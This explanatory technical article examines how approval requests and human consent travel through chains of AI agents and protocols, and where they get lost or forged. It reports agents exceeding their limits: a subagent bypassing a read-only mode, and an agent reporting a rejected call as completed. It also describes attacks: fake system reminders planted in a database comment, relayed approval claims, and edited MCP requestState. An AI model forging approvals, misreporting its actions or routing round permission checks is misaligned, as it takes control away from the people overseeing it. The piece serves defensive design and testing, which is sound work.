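If Dana says "don't touch the order data", the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But it finds her instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule where the limit has to hold. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so Claude may be less likely to ask her when it is unsure about refunds.

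### What a subagent inherits

If a parent session runs in `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` mode, that mode overrides a subagent's own setting. Anthropic warns developers who use its Agent SDK about this. Suppose the database team sets `permissionMode: default` in its agent's definition so that deletions will always prompt. If Dana's session runs in `bypassPermissions`, the agent does too, and the deletion goes ahead without a prompt.

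A subagent can also be less strict than its parent. According to the July 2026 edition of the subagent manual, a subagent's own setting applies when the main conversation is in Manual mode. A database agent defined with `bypassPermissions` could therefore delete the table without asking, even while Dana approves every action in her own conversation. Claude Code ignores this setting in subagents that come from plugins.

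Some calls prompt even in `bypassPermissions` mode:

- calls that match an explicit ask rule;
- tools from connectors that the organization has set to "ask";
- MCP tools whose server marks them as requiring user interaction;
- `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at critical locations, such as the user's home folder.

In a terminal, the prompt for the last group denies the command after two minutes unless someone presses a key. `delete_rows` isn't an `rm` command, so Claude Code gives it no special treatment unless the database team marks the tool or the shop writes an ask rule for it. The Agent SDK also has a tool policy called `always_ask`, but Anthropic says that in auto, plan and bypass modes Claude Code can approve a call under this policy before the application's approval function runs.

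In auto mode, Claude Code uses a classifier to review a subagent's task before the subagent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its work and report. If the classifier flags the report, the parent agent still receives it, with a warning at the top.

The first check matters most in a chain because, at delegation, the classifier can still compare the task with what Dana actually typed. Once the subagent is running, the classifier watching it treats the caller's instructions as the user's messages, so "Remove the old table orders_2019" looks like a request from Dana that names the table. The check at delegation works when the orchestrator calls the maintenance agent. But when the maintenance agent calls the database agent, the check presumably compares the new task with the orchestrator's wording, which might already name the table.

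Restrictions have sometimes failed to carry over to subagents. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in the forum thread *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode* that an agent in the read-only Ask mode had started a subagent to run queries on a local database, which the user stopped by hand. Someone who appeared to be Cursor staff agreed that the restriction should also apply to subagents, mentioned similar reports and asked for details to reproduce the fault. Claude Code had a similar gap until version 2.1.153, when a company's limits on MCP servers began to cover servers declared in a subagent's definition.

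### How often the classifier gets it wrong

Every automatic reviewer lets some dangerous actions through, and the published rates depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an independent measurement to Anthropic's own. It tested auto mode in 128 ambiguous server administration scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*.

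| Who reports it | What the test contained | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, on tests by Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks built to defeat the classifier | 12%, then 7% after changes |
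| Ji and colleagues | 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. The 81% comes from tasks where it was unclear how much the user had authorized. Many of the risky changes in those tests were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. Dana's request is ambiguous too, so the 81% may be more relevant to her, although the classifier would at least check an attempt to delete rows through an outside tool. Ji and colleagues tested an early version, and Anthropic has since switched to a newer model and given the classifier more context.

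In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize overwriting the history of a shared branch. A classifier could make the same mistake in Dana's chain, because she has asked for a cleanup and approved deleting a test table.

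Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so the gap may partly reflect who uses which mode and for what.

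Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with no permission checks. The models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

Cat Wu of Anthropic told Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, that the main risks in auto mode were far lower than with "the average human reviewer". That comparison fits someone who approves 97% of prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it doesn't present it as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes systems.

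### Who answers for an automatic yes

A more accurate classifier would still leave nobody accountable. If it let the deletion of `orders_2019` through, Dana could truthfully say that she had asked for a cleanup but never approved deleting that table. A log might show the classifier's decision, but it wouldn't name a person with the authority to permit the deletion. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code shows a warning dialog for the user to accept responsibility for whatever happens without permission checks. It saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions, so a single acceptance could cover a deletion months later.

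Supporters of fewer prompts can reply that a careless click is hardly better. Most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a record of those approvals would show who clicked but not that anyone had considered the risk. On this argument, whoever writes the rules should be accountable. The shop's head of finance could decide that agents may delete test tables, must never touch this year's orders, and must ask about older ones. That decision would be traceable to someone with the authority to make it, and Claude Code would enforce the ban on touching this year's orders in every mode if the shop wrote it as a deny rule.

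This reply is convincing for cases that the author of the rules foresaw. But Yan's participants mostly declined to decide in advance. The head of finance might reasonably do the same for a table like `orders_2019`, because whether to delete it depends on whether it contains refunds. An ask rule would leave that decision to a person, since it still prompts in both auto and bypass modes. If the shop deletes real order tables only a few times a year, the prompts shouldn't cause fatigue.

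## Does a request from deep in the chain reach a person?

Rules, sandboxes and classifiers settle most calls, but some requests still need Dana. Whether they reach her depends mainly on what passes them up the chain. The framework usually gets them to her, but a model or another company's program may not. Software carries most approval requests, because a gate has already stopped the call, while open questions more often depend on the agents in between to pass them on.

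The table shows what happens in each system to a request from the database agent, the third agent in Dana's chain. "Not documented" means that the maker's guide to the feature doesn't cover the case.

| System and request | Does it reach the top from the third agent? | What carries it | What it needs | With no person attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, any interrupt | Yes | Framework | A checkpointer on the outermost graph, and no code that swallows the exception | Stays paused until some program resumes it |
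| Eino, any interrupt | Yes | Framework, plus the code of any custom coordinating agent | Custom agents that pass the signal on | Stays paused until some program resumes it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, approval | Yes | Framework | `needsApproval` on the tool | The application decides |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, question | Only with a custom tool | Framework | An ask-the-human tool that needs approval | The application decides |
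| Microsoft Agent Framework, approval | Not documented | The code that calls each agent | An approval setting on the function | The run ends with an open request |
| Google ADK, confirmation | Not documented | Framework | A session store that supports confirmations | Waits for the application's response |
| Google ADK 2.0, question | Yes, inside one workflow | Framework | No code that catches `BaseException` | Waits for the application's response |
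| Strands Agents, interrupt | Yes from swarms and graphs; not documented for agents used as tools | Framework | An answer with the interrupt's identifier | Waits for the application's response |
| OpenRouter Agent SDK, approval or paused tool | Not documented | Framework | `requireApproval` or `onToolCalled` | Waits for the application's next call |
| Claude Code, permission prompt | Yes | Claude Code's software | Version 2.1.186 or later for background subagents | A hook can decide; otherwise Claude Code denies the call |
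| Claude Code, question | Only if both agents above pass it on | Models | Good instructions, or a custom MCP tool | The model guesses or stops |
| Magentic-UI, approval or question | No third level, since specialists work directly under the orchestrator | Orchestrator and action guards | "Always" setting for risky actions | A model can play the user |
| OpenCode, permission request | Not reliably in older versions, over the Agent Client Protocol | OpenCode and its client | An `ask` rule for the tool | The client decides; `run --auto` approves |
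| OpenCode, question | Not from the built-in general subagent; not documented for custom ones | OpenCode and its client | Permission to ask | Older versions could hang |
| MCP, form | Only if the server in the middle relays it | Every server and client on the way | Form support declared at each step | The server must not send the form |
| MCP, web page | The address needs the same relay, the answer doesn't | Servers and clients, then a browser | A page that requires sign-in | The server must not send the address |
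| A2A, question | Only if the middle agent pauses its own task too | Each agent's software or model | Code that links the two tasks | The task waits until the remote agent gives up |
| A2A, permission | Only if the middle agent passes it on, which is optional | Each agent's software or model | A separate route for the credential | The task stays paused |
| AG2 over A2A, question | Not without extra code | The client's `hitl_hook` | A custom executor in the middle agent | Waits indefinitely by default |
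| Agent Client Protocol, approval or question | Covers only the step from agent to editor | Agent and editor | A session ID the editor recognizes | The client can answer approvals by policy |
| CIBA, approval | Yes, outside the chain | Identity provider | A registered tool and the approver's identity | The request expires and the tool gets no token |

The last column varies far more than the others. In `dontAsk` mode, for example, Claude Code denies `AskUserQuestion` and any MCP tool that its server marks as requiring user interaction, even if the user has allowed them. A shop that marked its own `ask_operations_manager` tool that way couldn't use it in a nightly `dontAsk` run. In the OpenAI SDK, an application can use an `onApproval` function to approve or reject calls to the local shell and file-patching tools in code, without pausing the run.

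OpenCode's defaults are particularly loose. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, every agent by default asks for approval only before reading certain files that often hold secrets. The database agent's deletion would therefore run without a request unless the shop added an `ask` rule. A custom subagent also uses its own permissions, even if its parent's are stricter.

### Why a held call survives and a question may not

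When the database agent's model writes a `delete_rows` call for `orders_2019`, the software holds that call as data. The table's name therefore stays the same however many agents are above the database agent in the chain, and Dana's approval goes back to that call. The maintenance agent's model doesn't have to detect, interpret or repeat the request.

The question "Does `orders_2019` include refunds?" has no such protection once it becomes text in another agent's context. The maintenance agent can answer it or leave it out, and the run continues normally. Somebody will eventually notice a lost approval because the rows are still there, but a lost question may leave Dana with a report that presents a guess as fact.

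The losses also compound with each step. In Claude Code, the refund question needs four correct steps by models, two on the way up to Dana and two on the way back. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exchange would succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The 95% is illustrative, since nobody seems to have published a success rate for any of these systems.

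If the orchestrator addressed a subagent by name, a newer subagent might have taken that name while Dana was thinking. Since version 2.1.199, Claude Code refuses to deliver such a message and reports which agent it would have reached. This check does not protect the wording of the answer.

Claude Code handles a subagent's questions and approval requests differently, but questions don't inherently need separate handling. LangGraph and Eino carry both the same way, because the developer puts each into an interrupt. In the OpenAI SDK, an approval gate on an ask-the-human tool turns the question into a tool call held for approval.

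Approval requests also fail when no software connects the levels of the chain. A2A lets the middle agent decide whether to pass a permission request on, and MCP leaves the relay to the middle server's developers. Even a framework that controls the whole chain can be designed not to deliver requests, as Claude Code was for background subagents before June 2026. So the mechanism that carries a request is a safer guide to whether it will reach a person than whether it is a question or an approval.

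### Faults that users and developers reported

OpenCode gives each subagent its own session, so a subagent's permission request reached the editor over the Agent Client Protocol with a session ID the editor didn't recognize, and the run could hang. One of the competing fixes from contributors checked each parent session in turn until it found one the editor recognized. Its developer tested it with a subagent and with a subagent's own subagent, and both permission prompts appeared.

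OpenCode later added a changelog entry for correct handling of permission prompts in `acp-next`, its newer connection to editors. The entry doesn't mention subagents, so a team that depends on nested prompts should test them in its own editor.

GitHub's Copilot SDK had the same gap. According to *Subagent Tool Dispatch*, it affected tool calls and hooks as well as permission requests and questions. This supports looking at how a request is carried, because when the software can't match a request to a session, an approval request is no more likely to get through than a question.

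Sometimes the agent never sends the request. In *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor's command-line agent rejected a tool call without sending the editor a permission request, then reported the call as completed. Dana would have seen no request in her editor, and would then have been told that the call was completed. Someone replying on the forum confirmed both problems and passed them to Cursor's team, but did not announce a fix.

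Runs with nobody attached fail differently, because the agent can ask a question and wait for a reply that nobody can send. radical-beard (2026), in *fix: filter question tool and auto-approve permissions in non-interactive mode*, traced this to two faults in `opencode run`, the command for running OpenCode from a script. The command forbade questions for the session, but the code that chose the model's tools checked only the agent's permissions, and those of OpenCode's standard `build` agent allow questions. The question tool also skipped the permission check, so the session's ban didn't stop it.

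In the opposite fault, the command rejected every permission request automatically, and the model retried a few times before stopping. Users saw the command list some files and exit.

radical-beard proposed removing the question tool from these runs. If the model called it anyway, it would receive a message to use its best judgment and proceed. Permission requests would get an automatic yes unless the user chose stricter handling. This would stop the hang, but the model's guess would stand in for Dana's answer. The proposal was still open, although another user called it the best candidate for a fix.

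OpenCode 2 has since made automatic approval an explicit option. With `run --auto`, OpenCode approves each permission request once, without saving the approval for later requests, and still enforces deny rules. Under its permissions guide, other non-interactive clients decide how to handle approval requests. The guide doesn't cover questions in non-interactive runs.

The hang also occurred in a fork of OpenCode. sahrizvi (2026), in *fix: auto-resolve question tool in non-interactive contexts*, found that only a click in the terminal interface could end the wait. If another program, such as Claude Code's shell tool, started the agent, nobody could click, and that program waited too. The proposed fix answers the question automatically and tells the agent that the user didn't choose the answer, which at least gives the agent a reason to stop before a risky step.

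An agent that starts another one may not learn about a failed request either. *docs(acp): add permission configuration section and troubleshooting entries* covers older versions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system that can start coding agents over the Agent Client Protocol. With their default settings, a session stopped as soon as it tried to write a file or run a command, because it had no one to ask for permission. OpenClaw logged the error but didn't pass it to the agent that had started the session. The developers recommend a setting that denies the action and lets the session continue. In Dana's chain, the database agent could then report that it hadn't deleted the table.

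An agent can also fail to resume after a person answers its request. *LangSmith Studio Issue when resuming from an interrupt inside a subgraph* (hyunkyo, 2026), a post on LangChain's forum, describes a customer support graph with a supervisor and a billing subgraph. The supervisor paused to ask for the customer's name and resumed correctly after the answer. The billing subgraph then paused to ask for an order number, but in LangSmith Studio, LangChain's interface for running and inspecting agents, it repeated the question after each answer. The same graph resumed correctly from a local script.

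LangGraph reruns a paused step from its beginning, as "Carrying every pause to the top of the chain: interrupt and resume in LangGraph and Eino" explains, so it was normal for the billing step to start again. The fault was that `interrupt()` paused a second time instead of returning the order number. The server logged the run as succeeded, so monitoring that watched only for failed runs would have missed the fault.

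A respondent suspected the subgraph's per-thread memory and suggested switching to LangGraph's default mode. hyunkyo did so, saw the same loop, and asked a LangChain employee to look. The cause is uncertain, but the comparison with the script suggests that the interface in front of a framework can break a resume that the framework handles correctly.

### What Dana sees when the request arrives

When a request reaches Dana, she still needs to know what she is deciding. The systems differ in how much they show her, and a model may have written some of the text.

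| Request | Name of the asking agent | Action | Task that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI SDK approval, as in OpenAI's example | Yes | Tool name and exact arguments | No |
| Claude Code permission prompt | Yes | The held call | Only if she opens the subagent |
| Claude Code question | Only if the orchestrator mentions it | The orchestrator's wording | Whatever the orchestrator adds |
| LangGraph interrupt | Only if the payload includes it | Whatever the developer put in the payload | Only if the payload includes it |
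| Eino interrupt | Yes, in the address | Whatever the developer put in the request | The chain of agents, but not their tasks |
| MCP form through a middle server | Only if the middle server adds it | The original text or a paraphrase | Whatever the servers add |
| CIBA notification | The registered program | A short message | Usually no |

An approval item in the OpenAI SDK wouldn't show Dana that the maintenance agent had told the database agent to remove tables past their retention date, or that the work began with her own request to clean up old data. Without this context, she can check whether the action is dangerous but not whether it follows from her request.

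Claude Code's developers could recover the task from the subagent's transcript, a separate file that contains its messages, tool calls and results. LangGraph's event stream includes the path of each nested run. Either way, someone has to write code to show this information next to the approval button.

An explanation next to the exact call is more useful than either alone, provided that it can't replace the call. In benbrandt's proposal for version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, the prompt has a title and an optional description, both separate from the tool call or terminal command. According to Agent Client Protocol, this lets an agent add context for the user without accidentally overriding the tool call. The description might still contain a model's mistake, but Luis could compare it with the command.

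Some clients already receive enough detail to show a person what they are being asked to approve. *AGENT CLIENT PROTOCOL*, the developer notes of an OpenCode fork, lists the tool's name, its full input and the affected files among the contents of each permission request. An editor that displayed only the tool's name would leave out information it had received.

A question is harder to check once the orchestrator has reworded it. Suppose the database agent asks whether the table includes refunds, and the orchestrator asks Dana, "Is the 2019 data still needed?" She says no, thinking of the sales reports, and the database agent receives her answer as if it settled the question about refunds. Dana can't spot the change because she doesn't see the original question.

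Dana also has to notice the prompt, which is harder when Dana isn't watching the conversation. A change to the Zed code editor, *sidebar: Surface subagent permission requests*, marks the parent conversation as waiting when its subagent needs permission. OpenCode has run subagents in the background by default since version 2.3.0, and on Windows its taskbar button now flashes when a permission request or question is waiting.

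### A test for any chain

Whether a request reaches a person depends on the company's own agents and interface, so documentation can't fully answer the question. A team can test its system with a harmless copy of the delete tool that has the same approval gate but only writes the table's name to a log the agents can't reach. The copy should also log each time its code starts, to reveal steps that run twice.

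Testing questions takes more care, because a model might guess the right answer. The tester should have the agent ask for a random word, and choose that word only after the question appears. The agent then writes the answer to the log. If the log contains a different word, something in the chain invented or changed the answer. The question should also contain a random code, so the tester can check whether the original wording reached the screen.

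The team runs both requests at depths one to three, first from the orchestrator, then from the maintenance agent, then from the database agent. It should do the last run even if the second one worked, because a program that looks up only a session's immediate parent would handle the maintenance agent's prompt but lose the database agent's.

To test parallel requests, two database agents ask for approval at once, one for `test_a` and the other for `test_b`. The tester approves `test_b` first, then rejects `test_a`. Only `test_b` should appear in the log. To test questions, the tester gives each agent a different word, and the log shows whether the words were swapped. The team should then repeat the approval test with one agent making both calls, and reject `test_a` first. In OpenCode, a rejection also rejects every other pending permission request in the same session, so refusing `test_a`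 would also block `test_b`, and the log would stay empty.

To test a restart during the pause, the tester stops every process the company controls while the request is on the screen, starts them again and then answers. The log should contain one completed deletion. The tester has to use the same interface as Dana, because a script might pass the test even if the real interface loops. If requests may wait for days, the team should also install a new version of one agent before answering.

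To test the chain with no person attached, the tester starts it from a scheduled job with no terminal or editor and sets a time limit so that a hang counts as a result. The delete tool should not run, and the orchestrator's final report should list the deletion as waiting or denied by the system. Rivet's agentOS would fail this test with its default policy, which approves every request. Its `reject_all` policy selects an option to reject, and the request fails if the agent offers none.

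For each run, the tester notes whether the request appeared, whether its content was intact, whether the answer returned to the right agent and whether the action happened the right number of times. A single pass or fail result would not distinguish a request that never appeared from an answer that never returned.

A few runs of each case will probably expose most faults if only software carries the request, but the team needs many more if models carry it. If 20 runs in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 successful runs in a row, that limit falls to about 5%. A new model or a changed instruction can alter how an agent relays a question, so the team has to restart the count after either change.

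## Can an agent tell a person's approval from another agent's claim of one?

Suppose Dana's request has made its way up the chain, and the database agent now reads "Dana approved this" in a message from the maintenance agent. Any of these could be true:

- Dana approved this call, which deletes all 41,200 rows of `orders_2019`.
- She approved something else, such as deleting `test_orders` or starting the cleanup.
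- Another person answered, perhaps a colleague using a computer where she was still logged in.
- A model answered, because it inferred from "clean up old data" that she would agree.
- Nobody answered. A program returned a yes automatically, or an agent copied the sentence from a document.

The message is the same in all five cases, so the database agent's model can't tell them apart by reading it more carefully. The agent needs evidence that the sender couldn't have forged.

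### Approval as text and approval as a record

An approval can exist as text in a model's context, which combines the model's instructions, its task, messages from other agents and the results of tool calls. The words "Dana approved this" can come from any of these sources, including a tool result that contains a web page or a comment from a database table.

An approval can also be a record in the software that runs the tool. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, `state.approve(item)` stores a decision about one pending call, and the SDK checks for that decision before it runs the tool. The agents' models normally have no tool for changing this state, so if the maintenance agent writes that Dana approved, the call stays pending. The database agent's model therefore doesn't have to judge whether the claim is true.

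A record like this shows that the approval isn't just a model's claim. It also shows that the approval was for this call and not another, unless Dana has given a standing approval that covers both. But a colleague at her computer or code that approves everything could produce the same record, because the application writes it and the SDK doesn't check who clicked.

Developers can turn a record back into text by accident. Suppose the database team adds an argument to the delete tool:

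```json
{ "table": "orders_2019", "approved_by": "Dana" }
```

The database agent's model writes the tool's arguments, so this field contains only what the model has read or guessed, even though it would look like a convincing record in a log. A safer tool has no such argument and uses the call's identifier to look up the decision in a store that only the application can change.

That store has to be out of the agents' reach. If the shop kept its approvals in the database that the database agent maintains, an agent with a general query tool could add an approval itself. Coding agents have the same problem because they edit files on the computer that holds their permission settings. Claude Code asks for permission before its file tools edit the user's settings files. On October 30, Anthropic extended this check to the local copy of settings that an organization manages centrally.

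Another recent change weakens the protection. Claude can write mods, add-ons that run inside Claude Code and can call tools. Since November 9, those calls raise no permission prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule. In auto and bypass modes, mods that Claude writes also turn on without the user's approval. These changes suggest that Claude could call `delete_rows` through a mod without prompting Dana, although the auto-mode classifier might block the call first. Deny rules and the organization's policy still apply to mods, so a deny rule is now safer than an ask rule for a table that agents must never delete.

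### Claude Code's rule about other agents' messages

Before version 2.1.166, Claude Code did not always distinguish a user's approval from an agent's report of one. A message from one session to another could carry the user's authority, according to Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166*. Since that version, the receiving session refuses permission requests relayed by another session, and auto mode blocks them.

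Anthropic's current rule for subagents dates from version 2.1.198. A subagent follows instructions from the agent that launched it, but even that agent's messages can't count as the user's approval of a pending permission prompt. No agent's message can change a subagent's permission settings, its configuration or `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions. Only the permission system or the user's own messages can grant approval.

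Suppose the delete call is waiting at a prompt and the orchestrator sends the database agent "Dana approved this". The prompt stays open until Dana answers it, even if she already approved the deletion in her conversation with the orchestrator. She has to click a second time because the software can't distinguish an accurate relay from a mistaken one. That is a small inconvenience when the deletion is irreversible.

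The same rule covers agent teams and separate sessions that exchange messages. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another session and not from the user. If Dana refuses a teammate's action, the teammate can't get around her refusal by passing the action to another teammate.

Software enforces only part of this. When a message leads an agent to call a tool that needs permission, the software holds the call and shows the usual permission prompt. But Anthropic relies on instructions to stop Claude from changing its configuration at another session's request, or from asking another session to do something its own session has blocked. The permission prompt is the stronger protection because a model may fail to follow an instruction.

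Checking which account a message came from wouldn't distinguish Dana from her agents, because they run under her account. Claude Code, for example, restricts each session's inbox to one user of the computer, which only keeps out other people's sessions.

In auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. It treats another agent's claim of approval as untrusted input and reviews every message between agents before delivery. However, the classifier that monitors a subagent treats the caller's task as if the user had written it. "Dana approved deleting `orders_2019`" may therefore count for less as authorization than "Delete `orders_2019`", which doesn't mention her approval. An orchestrator that had misunderstood Dana would probably write the plain order.

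The rule also depends on the application keeping Dana's words separate from the agents' words. Anthropic's hosted platform for agents treats any user message the application posts as the user's intent. According to Anthropic, such a message can lead the server to allow a call it would otherwise deny. An A2A message from a client has the role "user" even if an agent wrote it. If the shop's application copied the maintenance agent's A2A messages into the platform as user messages, the platform would treat the claim "Dana approved this" as Dana's own statement.

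### Reports that imitate the system

Someone can also make text look as if it came from the software. Suppose they add a comment to the `orders_2019` table, copying the format of Claude Code's reminders and claiming that the user has approved all deletions. The database agent includes the comment in its report, and the next model up the chain might mistake it for a real notice.

Since version 2.1.210, Claude Code has scanned each subagent's final report before Claude reads it. If the report contains a tag that imitates Claude Code's own message tags, or a line that looks like the start of a new user turn, the scan inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text. It also adds a warning line at the top if the report imitates such a tag or mentions a permission setting such as `bypassPermissions`. The fake reminder in the table comment would trigger both the backslash and the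 warning.

The sentence "Dana approved deleting `orders_2019`" would probably trigger neither, because it doesn't imitate anything. The scan looks for patterns and doesn't judge whether a report is malicious or true. It also covers only the reports subagents return, so it wouldn't catch a false claim in a task the orchestrator sends down. In both cases, the permission check on the delete call provides the protection.

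### Approvals that nobody gave

Software can record an approval that no person gave. If Dana's main session is in plan mode when Claude starts a teammate, the teammate has to submit a plan before it changes anything. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives. The approval reaches the teammate from the supervising session, but neither that session's model nor Dana has reviewed the plan. Anthropic describes this as an intentional exception, and the teammate's edits and commands still go through permission checks.

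If the database agent were a teammate, its log could therefore show an approved plan to remove `orders_2019` that nobody had read.

Code between the person and the agent can also change a real answer, as hooks in Cowork's cloud sessions could until November 9. Anthropic has also reduced what hooks can approve there. Since October 30, if a hook allows an MCP tool call in auto mode, Claude Code ignores the approval and leaves the decision to the classifier or a permission prompt.

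### What an MCP server can check

The Model Context Protocol makes it harder to keep a record where other programs can't edit it. When a server needs Dana's answer, it ends the call and sends its state to the client in `requestState`. The client returns that state when it retries the call, and could edit it first.

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) shows how a client could fake a user's approval. A server asks the user to confirm deleting three files, and its notes contain the list of files and the current step. The client changes the step from 1 to 2 and replaces the list with the computer's password file. The server continues at step 2 as if the user had agreed. Encoding the notes in base64, a common way to turn data into plain characters, doesn't prevent this because anyone can decode them.

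The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to treat `requestState` as input that an attacker controls. If `requestState` affects authorization, access to data or the server's decisions, the server must protect it against changes. One method is an HMAC, a code that the server computes from `requestState` and a secret key. If the client edits `requestState`, the code no longer matches, and the client can't compute a new one without the key. Authenticated encryption also detects changes, and it hides the contents.

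The specification also recommends that the protected notes contain the user that the server has authenticated, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. A digest is a hash of the call's important arguments. The database server's notes on Dana's request might contain:

```json
{
  "user": "dana",
  "expires": "2026-11-12T14:10:00Z",
  "request_digest": "9f2c41d7",
  "table": "orders_2019",
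  "nonce": "K7QP"
}
```

The nonce is a random value that the server uses for only one request. Suppose the maintenance server, or someone who has taken a copy of the notes, tries to misuse them:

| What the database server receives | What rejects it |
|---|---|
| Notes for `test_orders`, edited to name `orders_2019` | The HMAC |
| Dana's notes, sent with the credentials of Luis, a developer at the shop | The user's name in the notes |
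| Notes from Friday's request, sent on Monday | The expiry time |
| Unedited notes from a call about `test_orders`, attached to a call about `orders_2019` | The digest |
| The same valid request, sent twice | Only the server's own list of used nonces |
| A valid request in which the client's model filled in the form | Nothing |

The last row matters most for Dana. The HMAC protects the server's notes but not Dana's answer, which travels in `inputResponses`, where the client can write anything. After every check has passed, the server has good evidence that an authorized client returned the right request in time, but it still has only the client's claim that Dana saw the form and agreed.

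Two of the checks are also weaker in a chain than with a single client. If the maintenance server connects with its own credentials, the notes contain the contractor's name instead of Dana's. Luis's answer to Dana's request would then pass, because the request and the answer arrive under the same name. If the task says only "Remove order data past its retention date", the digest covers that sentence but no particular table. The digest would still match if the database agent's model chose a different table on the second attempt, so the server should compare the table in its notes with the one it is about to delete.

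A server can store its notes itself and send the client only a reference, such as `pending:7f3a9c21`. This brings back a stored record that every copy of the server needs access to. The server still has to check who presents the reference and when, since a client could copy it from a log.

Körbächer also warns that servers should verify the notes before turning them into program objects, because in some languages a manipulated value could otherwise run an attacker's code, and that they need to keep the keys for checking older notes for as long as they accept answers. If the hosting company replaced its key during Dana's meeting and discarded the old one, the server would reject her genuine approval.

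### The consent link that reaches the wrong person

The server also has to establish who the user is. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the server must not rely on an identity that the client supplies, such as a message that reads "I am joe@example.com", unless it can verify that identity. The server should use the identity in the access token that the client obtained when the user signed in.

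Even with a verified client, the wrong person can complete a request. In URL mode, where the server sends the user to a web page, the specification describes an attack by a user called Alice on another user of the same server, Bob:

1. Alice uses a tool that needs access to an outside service, and the server creates a link for granting it.
2. Instead of opening the link, she tricks Bob into opening it.
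3. Bob signs in to the outside service and grants access, thinking that he is connecting his own account.
4. The server receives the result and assigns it to Alice, because she started the request.

Alice's session can now use Bob's account. Each step looks valid on its own, since the server is legitimate and Bob really signed in and clicked to agree. But the server never checked that the person who finished the process was the person who started it.

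MCP requires the server to check that the person who opens the link is the user signed in to the MCP client. The specification suggests that the link first lead to a page on the server's own site. That page reads the session cookie, a small browser file that identifies the signed-in user. It compares that user's permanent identifier with the one from the MCP client's sign-in, and sends the browser on to the outside service only if they match. The check must also work if an attacker edits the link, so a user name in the address wouldn't be enough.

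Deleting a table raises a similar risk. Luis could start the deletion of `orders_2019` and send Dana the link, and she might approve because she was expecting a page about her own cleanup. The check would stop this, because Dana didn't start the request.

But the same check causes difficulties when someone other than the requester must approve. If the head of finance has to approve Dana's request, the server needs to store the required approver's name, compare it with the name of the person on the page, and show that person who is asking and why. Dana herself can also fail the check. If the maintenance server called the database server under the contractor's name, her identity on the page wouldn't match it. A hosting company that received complaints about this should keep the check and ask for Dana's verified identity along with the call.

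### What A2A leaves open

The Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a standard way to pause for authorization, but it doesn't define what they receive in return. AGNTCY quotes the current working draft, which leaves four properties of the authorization undefined. For Dana's approval, each one leaves a question:

- **Scope.** Does her yes cover `orders_2019`, every table in the cleanup, or everything the database agent wants to do in this task?
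- **Representation.** Does the hosting company receive a signed token, an entry in a shared system, or the word "approved"?
- **Validity.** Can the database agent still use her approval tomorrow?
- **Revocation.** If the accountants object ten minutes later, how does she withdraw it, and how does the database agent find out?

The draft does forbid an agent from treating a task's change to the auth-required state as permission for anything. The agent also must not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension has defined it that way. If Dana approves the deletion of `orders_2019` and the maintenance agent then writes "Do `orders_2018` as well" in the same task, the database agent can't assume her approval covers that deletion too.

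An A2A request also has no field that names the operation. An agent publishes a list of its skills, but it has to work out from the message text which one the client wants. This makes precise approval difficult. A rule can match an MCP call to `delete_rows` by the tool's name, but an A2A message such as "Please tidy up the old order data" contains no name to match.

AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the client declares the operation and the data it concerns. The declaration could narrow the client's existing permissions but not add to them. Otherwise, a client could give itself a permission by declaring it, much as a model could by filling in the `approved_by` argument. Nobody has registered such an extension.

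Leaving this open is reasonable for a general protocol, since a bank and an online shop need different rules. But two companies that support A2A can't assume they mean the same thing by an approval, so they have to agree on a definition separately.

### Inside one process and between companies

If the shop runs all three agents in one application, it can easily keep approvals as records. The same software pauses the delete call, displays it, stores the decision and runs the tool, and no other company's program handles the decision. The application therefore doesn't need a signature to tell Dana's click from a sentence that a model wrote. The shop still has to make sure that the application checks who is logged in, that no code approves calls automatically, and that agents can't write to the approval records.

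This protection doesn't work when the contractor runs the maintenance agent and the hosting company runs the database agent. The contractor may have an accurate record of Dana's click, but the hosting company can't read it and receives only a message. Even a structured field in that message, such as `"approved": true`, is a claim by a program the hosting company doesn't control.

The hosting company can authenticate the contractor, which shows who sent the message. AGNTCY's identity system can also show which organization published the maintenance agent. Neither shows that Dana agreed to anything. A contract could make the contractor liable for false claims of approval, and that may be enough for low-risk actions. To check an approval for itself, the hosting company would need either an answer directly from Dana or evidence that the contractor can pass along but couldn't have produced.

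## Proving that a named person approved a specific action

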